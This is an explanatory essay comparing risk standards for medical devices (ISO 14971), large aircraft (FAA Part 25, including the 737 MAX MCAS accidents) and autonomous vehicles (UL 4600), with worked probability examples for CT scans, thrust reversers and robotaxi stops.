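ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions". The analysis therefore includes injuries that a device causes while working as intended, and manufacturers don't have to decide whether the device is "insufficient". Such injuries are hard to avoid in medicine. For example, the X-rays used to find tumours can also cause them.

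### Definitions

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines a hazard as Guide 51 does and adds no required cause. Four other definitions matter here:

- **Harm** has the same definition as in Guide 51. The committee meant it to include unwanted pregnancy and unreasonable psychological stress, such as the stress that can follow a false positive diagnosis.
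- A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to at least one hazard.
- The **intended use** is the use that the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and information describe. It typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the setting and how the device works.
- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". It may be deliberate or accidental.

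In ISO 26262, the manufacturer's intent helps determine what counts as a hazard. ISO 14971 uses that intent only to distinguish use from misuse, and requires the manufacturer to look for hazards in both.

An annex to ISO 14971 lists examples of hazards, including moving parts, X-rays, bacteria and latex. It also lists performance-related hazards, such as the quantity of a drug that a device delivers or the result of an examination. Wrong information can therefore be a hazard even if the device that produces it could not physically hurt anyone. IEC 61508 had no obvious place for the app that calls a poisonous mushroom edible. The app is not a medical device, but an analyst could classify its mistake as a performance-related hazard.

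### From hazard to harm

A hazard cannot hurt anyone until something creates a hazardous situation. ISO describes this as a sequence of events "or other circumstances (including normal use)". Analysts may then split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. The split is optional, and analysts can choose where to make it. In ISO's example, somebody has left the cover off a high-voltage terminal, and the hazardous situation could be either the missing cover or a person's contact with the terminal.

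Suppose the cover is off in one use in 1,000, someone touches the terminal in one of every 50 of those uses, and half of those contacts cause an injury. P, the probability of harm, is then 1/100,000 per use, whichever event is treated as the hazardous situation. If it is the missing cover, P1 is 1/1,000 and P2 is 1/100. If it is the contact, P1 is 1/50,000 and P2 is 1/2.

A malfunction is only one of the events that may lead to a hazardous situation. A trade column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) calls it a common mistake to treat the malfunction as the hazardous situation. Analysts who do this use the probability of a failure as P1 and get the risk wrong. They would also overlook any hazardous situation that arises without a failure.

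### A scan at the prescribed dose

A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray images from many angles, and a computer combines them into a picture of the inside of the body. Suppose the scanner is intended for examining adults' chests. The hazard is X-rays, and the hazardous situation is that the patient receives the prescribed dose. This happens in every normal scan, so P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, is 1.

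For P2, *Radiation Dose Estimation and Lifetime Attributable Risk of Radiation-Induced Cancer* (2025) gives an estimate for chest CT in COVID-19 patients. On average, the scans would cause 25.5 extra cancers per 100,000 people over their lifetimes. Hence

P = 1 × 0.000255 = 0.000255

or about one cancer in 3,900 scans. The average conceals large differences. The estimate is 75 per 100,000 for women aged 20 to 30, but 7.5 for men aged 71 to 80.

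These figures are estimates from models, not counts of patients who fell ill because of a scan. In *Low-energy ionizing radiation and carcinogenesis*, Rath, Oza and colleagues (2026) describe the cancer risk as proportional to the dose but warn that current models may underestimate it. The manufacturer would have to record that uncertainty with the estimate.

### Reducing the risk

If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must reduce it in the same order as in Guide 51, first through design, then protection, then warnings. For the scanner, these might be a more sensitive detector that needs less radiation, lead screens, and instructions to use the lowest dose that gives a usable image. The manufacturer cannot remove the X-rays, because they produce the image.

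In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, Jos van Vroonhoven, who works for Philips and led the group responsible for the standard, explains how far such reductions should go. A well-known principle for radiation is that the dose to any person must be as low as reasonably achievable.

Van Vroonhoven also advises against estimating a device's risk as if it lacked a protection that it always has. Analysts working with IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, by contrast, estimate risk without the planned protection.

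Clause 7.5 of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether reducing one risk increases another. For example, halving the radiation dose would prevent about 128 of the 255 cancers expected in a million scans, but it can also make the images grainier. If doctors then missed treatable disease in 500 more patients, the change would probably do more harm than good.

This check would also cover case D, in which a car brakes correctly for a child and the driver behind breaks a wrist. Automatic braking is a measure to reduce the risk of hitting somebody, but it can create a new hazardous situation for the driver behind. ISO 14971 does not govern cars, but an engineer who applied clause 7.5 to the brake would have to assess the danger to that driver, even if the brake had not malfunctioned and its specification was sufficient.

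### Weighing benefit against risk

The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. ISO 14971 does not specify how much is acceptable. The manufacturer's top management must set a policy for deciding this, based on regulations and international standards, that also takes into account current good practice and the known concerns of the people affected.

Suppose the manufacturer normally accepts one cancer in 100,000 scans. Even if 25.5 per 100,000 is the lowest rate it can practicably achieve, the scanner's risk is more than 25 times the limit. The manufacturer may then examine whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. If they don't, it can change the device or its intended use; otherwise, the risk remains unacceptable. Only health benefits count, because the committee excluded economic and business advantages from this comparison.

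The result depends heavily on who is scanned. Suppose scanning patients with worrying symptoms saves one life in 200, or 500 per 100,000 scans, against 25.5 cancers caused, some of which doctors will cure. Scanning healthy people as a check-up might save only one life in 10,000, or 10 per 100,000. If half of the 25.5 cancers were fatal, these check-up scans would kill more people than they saved, even with the same scanner and dose. A manufacturer could respond by limiting the intended use to patients with symptoms.

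ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to judge all the residual risks together, in relation to the benefits. Van Vroonhoven points out that several small risks may add up to an unexpectedly large one. The requirement partly answers Ladkin's objection to IEC 61508, that a new jet fuel could meet every separate limit and still increase the total number of deaths.

Finally, the manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks. Van Vroonhoven's examples include reddened skin after radiation therapy and blood in the urine after a machine has broken up kidney stones. These are side effects of successful treatment. A doctor who knows about them can choose a different device for a particular patient, though that choice is outside the scope of the standard.

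### The same scanner with a software fault

Now suppose a software fault makes the scanner deliver ten times the prescribed dose once in 10,000 scans. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, P2 is also ten times as high. *Incidence and Mortality Life-Attributable Risks for Patients Subjected to Recurrent CT Examinations* (2024) gives figures that rise at a similar rate, from one cancer in 2,000 people at 10 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) to one fatal cancer in 200 at 100 millisieverts.

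| | Prescribed dose | Tenfold overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | X-rays | X-rays |
| Sequence of events | Staff scan the patient as instructed | The software sets the dose too high and nobody notices |
| P1, per scan | Almost 1 | 0.0001 |
| P2 | 0.000255 | 0.00255 |
| P, per scan | 0.000255 | 0.000000255 |
| Expected cancers in a million scans | 255 | About 0.26 |

On these figures, correct scans cause about a thousand times as many cancers as overdoses do. The two risks would be equal only if the fault affected one scan in ten. An analysis limited to malfunctions would therefore cover the 0.26 cancers from overdoses and omit the 255 from correct scans.

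The overdose still deserves attention because the extra radiation does little or nothing for the patient and may be easy to prevent, for example with a separate circuit that switches off the beam at a fixed limit. A much larger overdose could also burn the skin, which analysts would assess as a separate harm with its own probability and severity.

The least reliable number in the table is the invented fault rate of one in 10,000. ISO accepts that there is no consensus on how to calculate the probability of a systematic fault, such as a programming mistake. The estimate of harm from normal use may therefore be better supported than the estimate of harm from the fault. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it must list the possible consequences and apply acceptance criteria it set in advance for such cases.

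Both columns belong in the scanner's risk management file, the records that link every identified hazard to its analysis, controls and residual risk. Car engineers would have to decide whether a danger belonged under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or neither. Under ISO 14971, engineers analyse the two situations separately but apply the same procedure to both.

### Why this suits medicine

A device's stated intended use defines which patients to consider and what the device is supposed to do for them. This limits the calculation enough for analysts to estimate the harm and the benefit from clinical evidence, incident reports and data from similar devices.

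The risk of cancer from a scan is also easier to justify because the patient who bears it is usually the one who hopes to gain from the diagnosis. A doctor can explain the risk, and the patient may refuse the scan. When a car brakes in an emergency and the driver following it breaks his wrist, he gets no benefit from the stop, and nobody asked him beforehand whether he accepted the risk.

### When the people harmed do not benefit

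Some risks from medical devices fall on people other than the patient. A radiographer who works near a scanner may receive stray radiation but no medical benefit. ISO 14971 covers such risks because it includes harm to users and bystanders. But its clause on weighing benefit against risk doesn't require manufacturers to consider whether the same people receive both. Taken literally, it would let a manufacturer offset cancers among radiographers against benefits to patients. The principle of keeping everyone's dose as low as reasonably achievable limits this, as do any regulations on staff exposure, but neither settles whether it is fair to expose staff to the remaining risk for patients' benefit.

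Averaging across patients can cause a similar problem. A scan may be worthwhile for the average patient but not for a young woman, whose estimated cancer risk from the scan is ten times that of an old man. Manufacturers can exclude vulnerable groups from the intended use, but the clause does not require a separate comparison for each group. ISO 21448 is stricter on this point because it rules out known scenarios that create an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

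A manufacturer that excludes a group from the intended use must still consider foreseeable misuse on that group. If the scanner is meant for adults, the manufacturer can easily predict that a busy hospital will sometimes scan a child with adult settings. *Factors Associated With CT Scan Repetition in Pediatrics* (2026) gives projections of 25.8 to 33.9 solid cancers per 10,000 scans of the abdomen and pelvis in girls, and 13.1 to 14.8 in boys. These figures are not directly comparable with those for adult chest scans, which cover a different part of the body, but they show why this misuse belongs in the risk management file.

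The total number of scans is harder to address. *Direct measurement of radiation exposure dose to individual organs* (2021) notes that even a small individual risk leads to a considerable number of cancers when many people have scans. *Incidence and Mortality Life-Attributable Risks for Patients Subjected to Recurrent CT Examinations* attributes about 0.7% of the cancers diagnosed in France in 2015 to medical imaging. Some of that imaging may have been unnecessary. A manufacturer can warn against needless scans, but ISO 14971 leaves the decision to scan a particular patient to doctors.

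### Errors within the stated accuracy

Software that interprets scans can also cause harm in normal use, because even a good program makes mistakes. In 2023, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and BSI published joint guidance on machine learning, known as 34971. According to AAMI (2023), the guidance grew out of a 2022 report that the US Food and Drug Administration had recognised as suitable for meeting legal requirements for medical devices.

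BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) leaves the ISO 14971 process unchanged and explains how to apply it. It warns that a system can learn incorrectly, draw a wrong conclusion and recommend something harmful. Its example is a program that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It also warns that manufacturers may overlook hazards because they have little experience with similar devices.

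ISO (2026) followed with an international guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, published on 17 June. It too keeps the existing process. The final draft, ISO (2026), separates two tests that are easy to confuse. One determines whether the device's performance meets its acceptance criteria, and the other whether its risks are acceptable. Developers should set the performance criteria at the start, so that they cannot adjust them to fit the test results.

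Suppose a program looks for lung cancer in chest scans. Its manufacturer states that it detects 95% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people scanned, 100 have cancer. Performing exactly as stated, the program misses five of the cancers and raises false alarms for 990 of the 9,900 healthy people.

All these errors belong in the risk analysis because the ISO 14971 process still applies. The standard's examples include an incorrect measurement that the user does not notice, which leads to a wrong diagnosis and lets the disease progress. If a radiologist catches three of the five missed cancers, two patients in 10,000 are in a hazardous situation, so P1 is 0.0002. P2 is the probability that the delayed diagnosis makes their illness worse.

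The false alarms can do harm too. By the earlier estimate, if all 990 people had another chest scan, the radiation would cause about 0.25 extra cancers. Many would also be frightened. The committee counts only "unreasonable" stress as harm and doesn't define the word, so a manufacturer could argue that a few days of worry is reasonable in exchange for finding 95 cancers.

A single accuracy figure can also hide poor results for a minority. If the program detects 97% of cancers in nine-tenths of the patients with cancer but only 77% in the rest, its overall detection rate is still 95%. Yet it is almost eight times as likely to miss a cancer in a patient from the smaller group. An August 2025 draft of the guide, ISO's *Medical devices*, recommends disclosing such differences and allows the manufacturer to restrict the intended use because of them.

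The August 2025 draft's advice on staffing called for specialists in machine learning who could identify ways in which the device "can fail". The February 2026 draft instead called for them to identify "hazardous situations that can occur". The new wording fits ISO 14971 better, because a program that misses five cancers in 100 may be performing exactly as specified.

The guide's published scope excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, an exclusion absent from the August 2025 draft. ISO 14971 covers software, so it still applies to a medical device built on a language model, but the manufacturer has to do the risk analysis without the guide. The manufacturer can at least start from the device's intended use, whereas a general-purpose model may not have one.

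## How does aircraft certification separate working from failing?

Aircraft rules, like ISO 14971, cover both systems that work and systems that fail, but they do so in separate paragraphs and set probability limits only for failures. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the rules for large aircraft as Part 25 of the aviation regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching set, CS-25.

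### Performing as intended

Section 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". Section 25.1309 divides equipment into two groups. The first, covered by paragraph (a)(1), is equipment that the rules require or whose improper functioning would reduce safety. This equipment must perform as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet, including turbulence, lightning and rain.

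Paragraph (a)(2) covers everything else, such as passenger entertainment. This equipment doesn't have to work, but it must not adversely affect safety, whether it is "functioning normally or abnormally". The wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised both sections. EASA's text instead requires that such equipment not be a source of danger in itself, which the FAA considers to mean much the same.

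The rule therefore directly prohibits a seat-back screen from endangering people while it works normally, but it has no equally direct prohibition for flight controls that do harm while performing as intended. Other parts of the regulations partly fill this gap by specifying how the aircraft must handle. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on complying with section 25.1309, manufacturers should also confirm that essential equipment, when functioning normally, does not interfere with other essential equipment.

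### Failure conditions

Paragraph (b) limits how probable each "failure condition" may be, a term the FAA defines using "failure" and "error". A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, whether it loses a function or performs it wrongly. An error is a mistake by the crew or maintenance staff, or one in requirements, design or implementation. A failure condition is a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and is wholly or partly caused by at least one failure or error.

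The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), the first version of this guidance, already defined errors to include mistakes in specification.

If these rules applied to the emergency brake, the short circuit in case A would be a failure. Forgetting cyclists in case B would be an error in the requirements, so analysts would not have to argue about whether the brake had malfunctioned. Case C would violate paragraph (a)(1), because low sun is an ordinary condition in which the brake has to perform as intended. Case D, in which the brake correctly stops for a child and the driver behind is hurt, would not be a failure condition, because no failure or error contributed to the injury.

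### One in a billion

The more severe a failure condition is, the less probable it must be. The table gives the FAA's classes, with average probabilities per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effects | Required probability | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | May be "probable" | About 10⁻³ |
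| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | "Remote" | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | "Extremely remote" | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

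10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. This fits the FAA's description of "extremely improbable" as not expected in the life of the whole fleet. But if there were 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

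A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so designers normally need at least two independent safeguards. IEC 61508's strictest level, SIL 4, also extends down to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, but that figure applies to a safety function, while the aircraft figure applies to an effect on the aircraft, whichever systems produce it.

### What changed in 2024

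The new rule took effect on 26 September 2024. It put the severity classes and probability terms into the regulations and added the "hazardous" class, which European rules already had. It also wrote the ban on catastrophic single failures into section 25.1309. It removed the requirement in section 25.1301 that all equipment function properly once installed, so a broken entertainment screen no longer matters for certification unless it can do harm.

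The largest technical change concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. For example, a backup pump may have been broken for months before the main pump fails. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must be at most 1 in 1,000. In the FAA's example, the other failure must then occur no more than about once per million flight hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

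The accompanying guidance replaced a version from 1988. It implements a 2020 instruction from Congress, given after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them.

### Assessing a thrust reverser

Early in the design, manufacturers begin a functional hazard assessment to find failure conditions. The industry guide ARP4761, revised in 2023 as ARP4761A, describes techniques that the FAA accepts. The analysts list what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do, then work out what would happen in each phase of flight if a function were lost or went wrong. They rate the effects on the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground. Unlike the automotive HARA, the assessment has no separate score for exposure or controllability. Analysts consider the crew's ability to cope when they choose the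 severity class, which sets the probability limit.

Take the function of reversing an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. An assessment might include these failure conditions:

| What happens | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A reverser deploys in flight | The pilots may lose control | Catastrophic |
| A reverser moves while a mechanic is working on it | One person may die | Hazardous |
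| Only one of two reversers deploys after landing | The aircraft pulls to one side | Major |
| Neither deploys after landing | The aircraft needs more runway | Major |
| A light wrongly shows an unlocked reverser | The crew have more to check | Minor |

These ratings are illustrations, and a short or icy runway could make the two major conditions more severe. For deployment in flight, the rules allow the manufacturer either to show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely, or to assume that it cannot and meet the limits of paragraph (b).

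Measures against one of these conditions can make another more likely. A lock that prevents a reverser from deploying in flight may also keep it shut on the runway. Canada's aviation authority wanted the 2024 rule to emphasise this balance. The FAA declined, saying that existing requirements, including paragraph (a)(1), already covered whether a reverser is available when needed.

Some of the harms assessed can arise without a broken part. The guidance tells analysts to consider "normal system responses to unusual and abnormal external factors". Suppose the lock opens only when sensors detect weight on the wheels, and the aircraft touches down too lightly on a wet runway to trigger them. The lock then stays shut as its designers specified, much as the braking software at Warsaw behaved as specified. An analyst who follows the guidance should find this. The guidance also covers equipment that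 is dangerous in itself, such as pressure bottles, both in normal operation and after a failure.

If a reverser deploys correctly and the blast throws a stone at a member of the ground crew, a careful analyst would probably record the danger. But it is not a failure condition unless someone made an error, so paragraph (b) gives it no severity class or probability limit. The same would apply if an autopilot correctly dived to avoid another aircraft and the dive broke a flight attendant's ankle.

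### How MCAS brought down two aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known test of these rules. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

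The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS, which operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. The pilots could stop or reverse its commands with switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

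On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake to warn that the wings might be about to lose lift. The two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. Later in the flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

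On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar fault, with the sensors disagreeing by about 59 degrees. Its crew apparently did use the switches that disconnect the electric motor driving the stabiliser. But by then the aircraft was so badly out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently reconnected. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) puts the earlier crash at about twelve minutes after take-off and this one at about six.

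### A "major" failure condition

Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. Its functional hazard assessment listed "uncommanded MCAS" activation, including activation that moved the stabiliser as far as MCAS could move it. Boeing classified this as major in normal flight.

The classification greatly affected the design. A major failure condition is allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours. That rate is a tenth of the limit for a major condition but 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Under its guidance at the time, *AC 25.1309-1A*, the FAA also did not generally accept that a single failure could be extremely improbable. A catastrophic rating would therefore have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor was enough to cause the accident.

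Boeing based the rating on how it expected pilots to react. According to the NTSB, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, could counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill, and would immediately trim away the extra force on the column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes disconnecting the motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

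Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots felt the column grow heavier, and could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the shaking column or the warnings about conflicting speeds and altitudes that the crews of both lost aircraft faced all at once.

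The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots. It also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

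On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor fault, the pilots disconnected the motor and flew on to their destination. They disconnected it only after several nose-down movements, and the captain reconnected it once before disconnecting it for good. That flight shows that recovery was possible, but not that designers could rely on it. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed.

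### The function and its analysis

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, also reviewed how the FAA had approved the flight controls. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the process for approving changes to an existing aircraft dealt well with separate changes but not with their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors.

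Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during development. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that it had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had helped hide the consequences. Boeing reassessed the hazard after revising MCAS in March 2016, again with pilots in a simulator, and kept the same classification.

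Reuters quotes the panel's finding that MCAS had not been evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

In the MAX crashes, the MCAS software received a high angle reading and responded as specified. But the reading came from a failed sensor, and MCAS as a whole did not perform its intended function, because it pushed the nose down when the real angle gave no reason to. The FAA's definitions cover this case. Boeing's analysts had identified the hazard but underestimated its severity, so a wider definition of "hazard" would not have added it to their list.

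The most obvious flaw is therefore in the failure analysis, since a correct classification would have required Boeing to protect MCAS against a single bad sensor. However, the intended function was also dangerous. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of control MCAS had over the stabiliser as three separate safety issues. Repeating a command after five seconds makes sense if the angle is still too high. If the sensor is stuck, the same rule lets MCAS repeatedly counteract the pilots' inputs until they disconnect it.

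A second sensor would have made the accidents far less likely, but MCAS would still have behaved this way if both sensors had been wrong. Its requirements were evidently written for a true reading, and the simulator tests examined a moving stabiliser without simulating what made it move. Neither combined the false reading, the repeated commands and a crew dealing with several alarms. The best explanation therefore seems to be the gap between the function and the failure analysis, which led to the mistaken classification. An analyst who had traced one false reading from the sensor to the pilots would have had a good chance of finding all three safety issues.

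The 2024 guidance partly closes this gap. Manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a failure and can be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and how the number of failure conditions may affect the crew's performance.

But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the signs of a failure are recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the response succeeds. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flight hours, and one crew in 100 fails to recover from it. That causes a catastrophe every 100 million hours, ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. An analysis that treats recovery as certain would show no catastrophes. The guidance limits this problem by warning manufacturers not to rely on the crew in place of a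 sound design, but it leaves the judgement to them and the FAA.

### Intended function and machine learning

Aviation authorities are keeping the idea of an intended function for software that learns from examples, although it is harder to check such software against its intended function. For complex systems, the FAA's guidance relies on development assurance, in which engineers validate that the requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the design meets them. A program trained on pictures of runways may not have a complete set of requirements to validate.

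EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning adds "learning assurance", which is meant to give confidence that a trained model supports the intended function. Manufacturers also have to define the conditions in which the model is meant to operate. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because a test done before certification remains good evidence only if the model doesn't change. SAE and EUROCAE, the industry bodies that publish the guides manufacturers use for conventional systems, have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324.

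These methods address whether a model does what its makers intended. For MCAS, the harder problem was deciding what the system should do when it received false information. The makers of a runway detector must likewise decide what it should do when its camera is dirty, and they cannot settle that by collecting more pictures of runways.

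## What changes when UL 4600 starts from losses?

Aircraft certification limits the probability of a harm only if a failure or an error contributed to it. UL 4600, the American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, has no such condition. A developer who follows it must argue that the total risk of losses is acceptable, and an injury counts as a loss whatever caused it.

The standards organisation UL published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL also intends the standard for small drones and for driverless machines in mining and agriculture.

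US federal law does not require developers to follow UL 4600. In May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). But in a 2020 notice, NHTSA listed UL 4600, functional safety and SOTIF among the ways to minimise risk during development.

### Safe, risk and loss

UL 4600 sets out what a developer's safety case has to cover, and does not contain a driving test. A safety case consists of claims, arguments for them and supporting evidence. Koopman (2021) gives the example claim "System avoids pedestrians". The argument is that the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't. Each of those steps is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, such as tests or simulations.

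Koopman and Widen summarise the main definitions:

- **Safe** means having an acceptable risk for the whole item after risk reduction, as the safety case defines it.
- **Risk** is the combination of the probability of a loss event and its severity.
- A **loss** is a "substantive adverse outcome". Losses range from damage to property or the environment, through injury or death of animals, to injury or death of people.

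UL 4600 counts a crushed bumper, a dead dog and a polluted river as losses, though ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 count none of them as harm.

According to UL (2023), the item includes the car as well as any infrastructure, services and support that materially affect safety, such as a route planner on a remote server.

UL 4600 provides long lists of "prompt elements" to help developers find possible losses. These include broken hardware, misleading sensor data, biased training data, careless pedestrians and changes in the surroundings over the years. One example is a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street among hoses and burning debris, the traffic signals are out, and injured people are calling robotaxis to take them to hospital.

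The developer has to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, but the car doesn't have to cope with every situation. The developer often excludes a situation from the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate), and then has to argue that the exclusion itself is not too dangerous. UL's example is a car that is not meant to drive in snow. Snow may still fall during a trip, so the developer has to show that the car can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough where the car operates for the extra risk from such stops to be acceptable.

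A developer who decided to leave out the cyclists in case B would also have to explain what the car does when one appears. A prompt might remind a developer who had forgotten them, although UL warns that its lists of prompts are incomplete.

### Adding up the risk

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 usually deal with hazards one at a time, and Koopman and Widen note that the standard doesn't explicitly require them to work out the total risk. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risk for the whole item.

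Suppose a car has 50 unrelated hazards, each of which kills one person every 10 billion kilometres. An engineer could reasonably call any one of them negligible. Together they kill one person every 200 million kilometres, which is too many if the developer has promised no more than one death every 500 million kilometres.

Adding up losses works well for deaths, but a total that also included injured dogs and damaged bumpers would need a common scale. UL treats comparing different kinds of loss as an ethical question outside the standard's scope. A developer can avoid the comparison by keeping a separate total, with its own limit, for each kind of loss.

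The total is only as accurate as the estimates in it, so UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measurement with a threshold that supports or refutes a claim in the safety case. "This camera misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an indicator because it has no threshold for how many the camera may miss.

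For case D, in which the car brakes correctly for a child and the car behind hits it, the claim might be that correct hard stops lead to at most one such collision in 100,000 hours, the rate used in the earlier calculation. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 300,000 hours in 30 days, so at that rate the developer should expect about three collisions.

The developer could set the threshold at eight collisions, because eight or more would occur in only about 1% of such periods if the claim were true. Even four collisions would not refute the claim, but if the fleet reached eight, the developer would have to treat the claim as false and revise the safety case.

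A second indicator, the number of hard stops with another car close behind, could give the developer an earlier warning, before anybody is hurt. On the earlier assumptions, the fleet should make about 30 hard stops in the same period, six of them (one in five) with another car close behind. If the cars record 15 such stops instead of six, the assumption of one in five is almost certainly wrong. If half of those following drivers still fail to stop, the expected rate is one collision in 40,000 hours.

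### Case D and the blocked fire engine

An analyst who starts from losses can write down "the driver behind is hurt in a rear-end collision" and then look for everything that could lead to it, including a short circuit, a misread road sign and a correct stop for a child. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the brake malfunctioned or its specification was insufficient, but still has to recognize that the driver behind could be hurt.

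The same approach works for a robotaxi that stops for safety and holds up a fire engine. A death in the burning house is a loss, and the snow example already treats stopping in a lane as a source of risk. Suppose a fleet's cars stop in their lanes 2,000 times a year, one stop in 100 delays an emergency vehicle, and one such delay in 50 costs a life. The expected number of deaths is

2,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.4 a year

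If the stops prevent fewer than 0.4 crash deaths a year, the cars should do something else, such as pulling over. The third assumption is the hardest to check, because nobody has definitively linked an injury to the incidents in San Francisco.

UL 4600's scope still excludes some causes of loss. It leaves out airbags and seat belts as general vehicle safety, so an airbag that injures a small passenger by inflating correctly is outside this standard too. It also leaves out how well people supervise or remotely drive a vehicle. In the January 2026 school-bus incident, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus was not signalling. UL 4600 would require a developer to identify the assistant's role in keeping the car safe, but it doesn't cover how to ensure that assistants answer correctly.

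### Who decides what is acceptable?

The developer writes the safety case, which defines how much risk is acceptable. UL excludes the question of how much risk society accepts. This is understandable, because a technical committee has no authority to answer it, but two developers could therefore conform to the standard with very different limits on acceptable risk.

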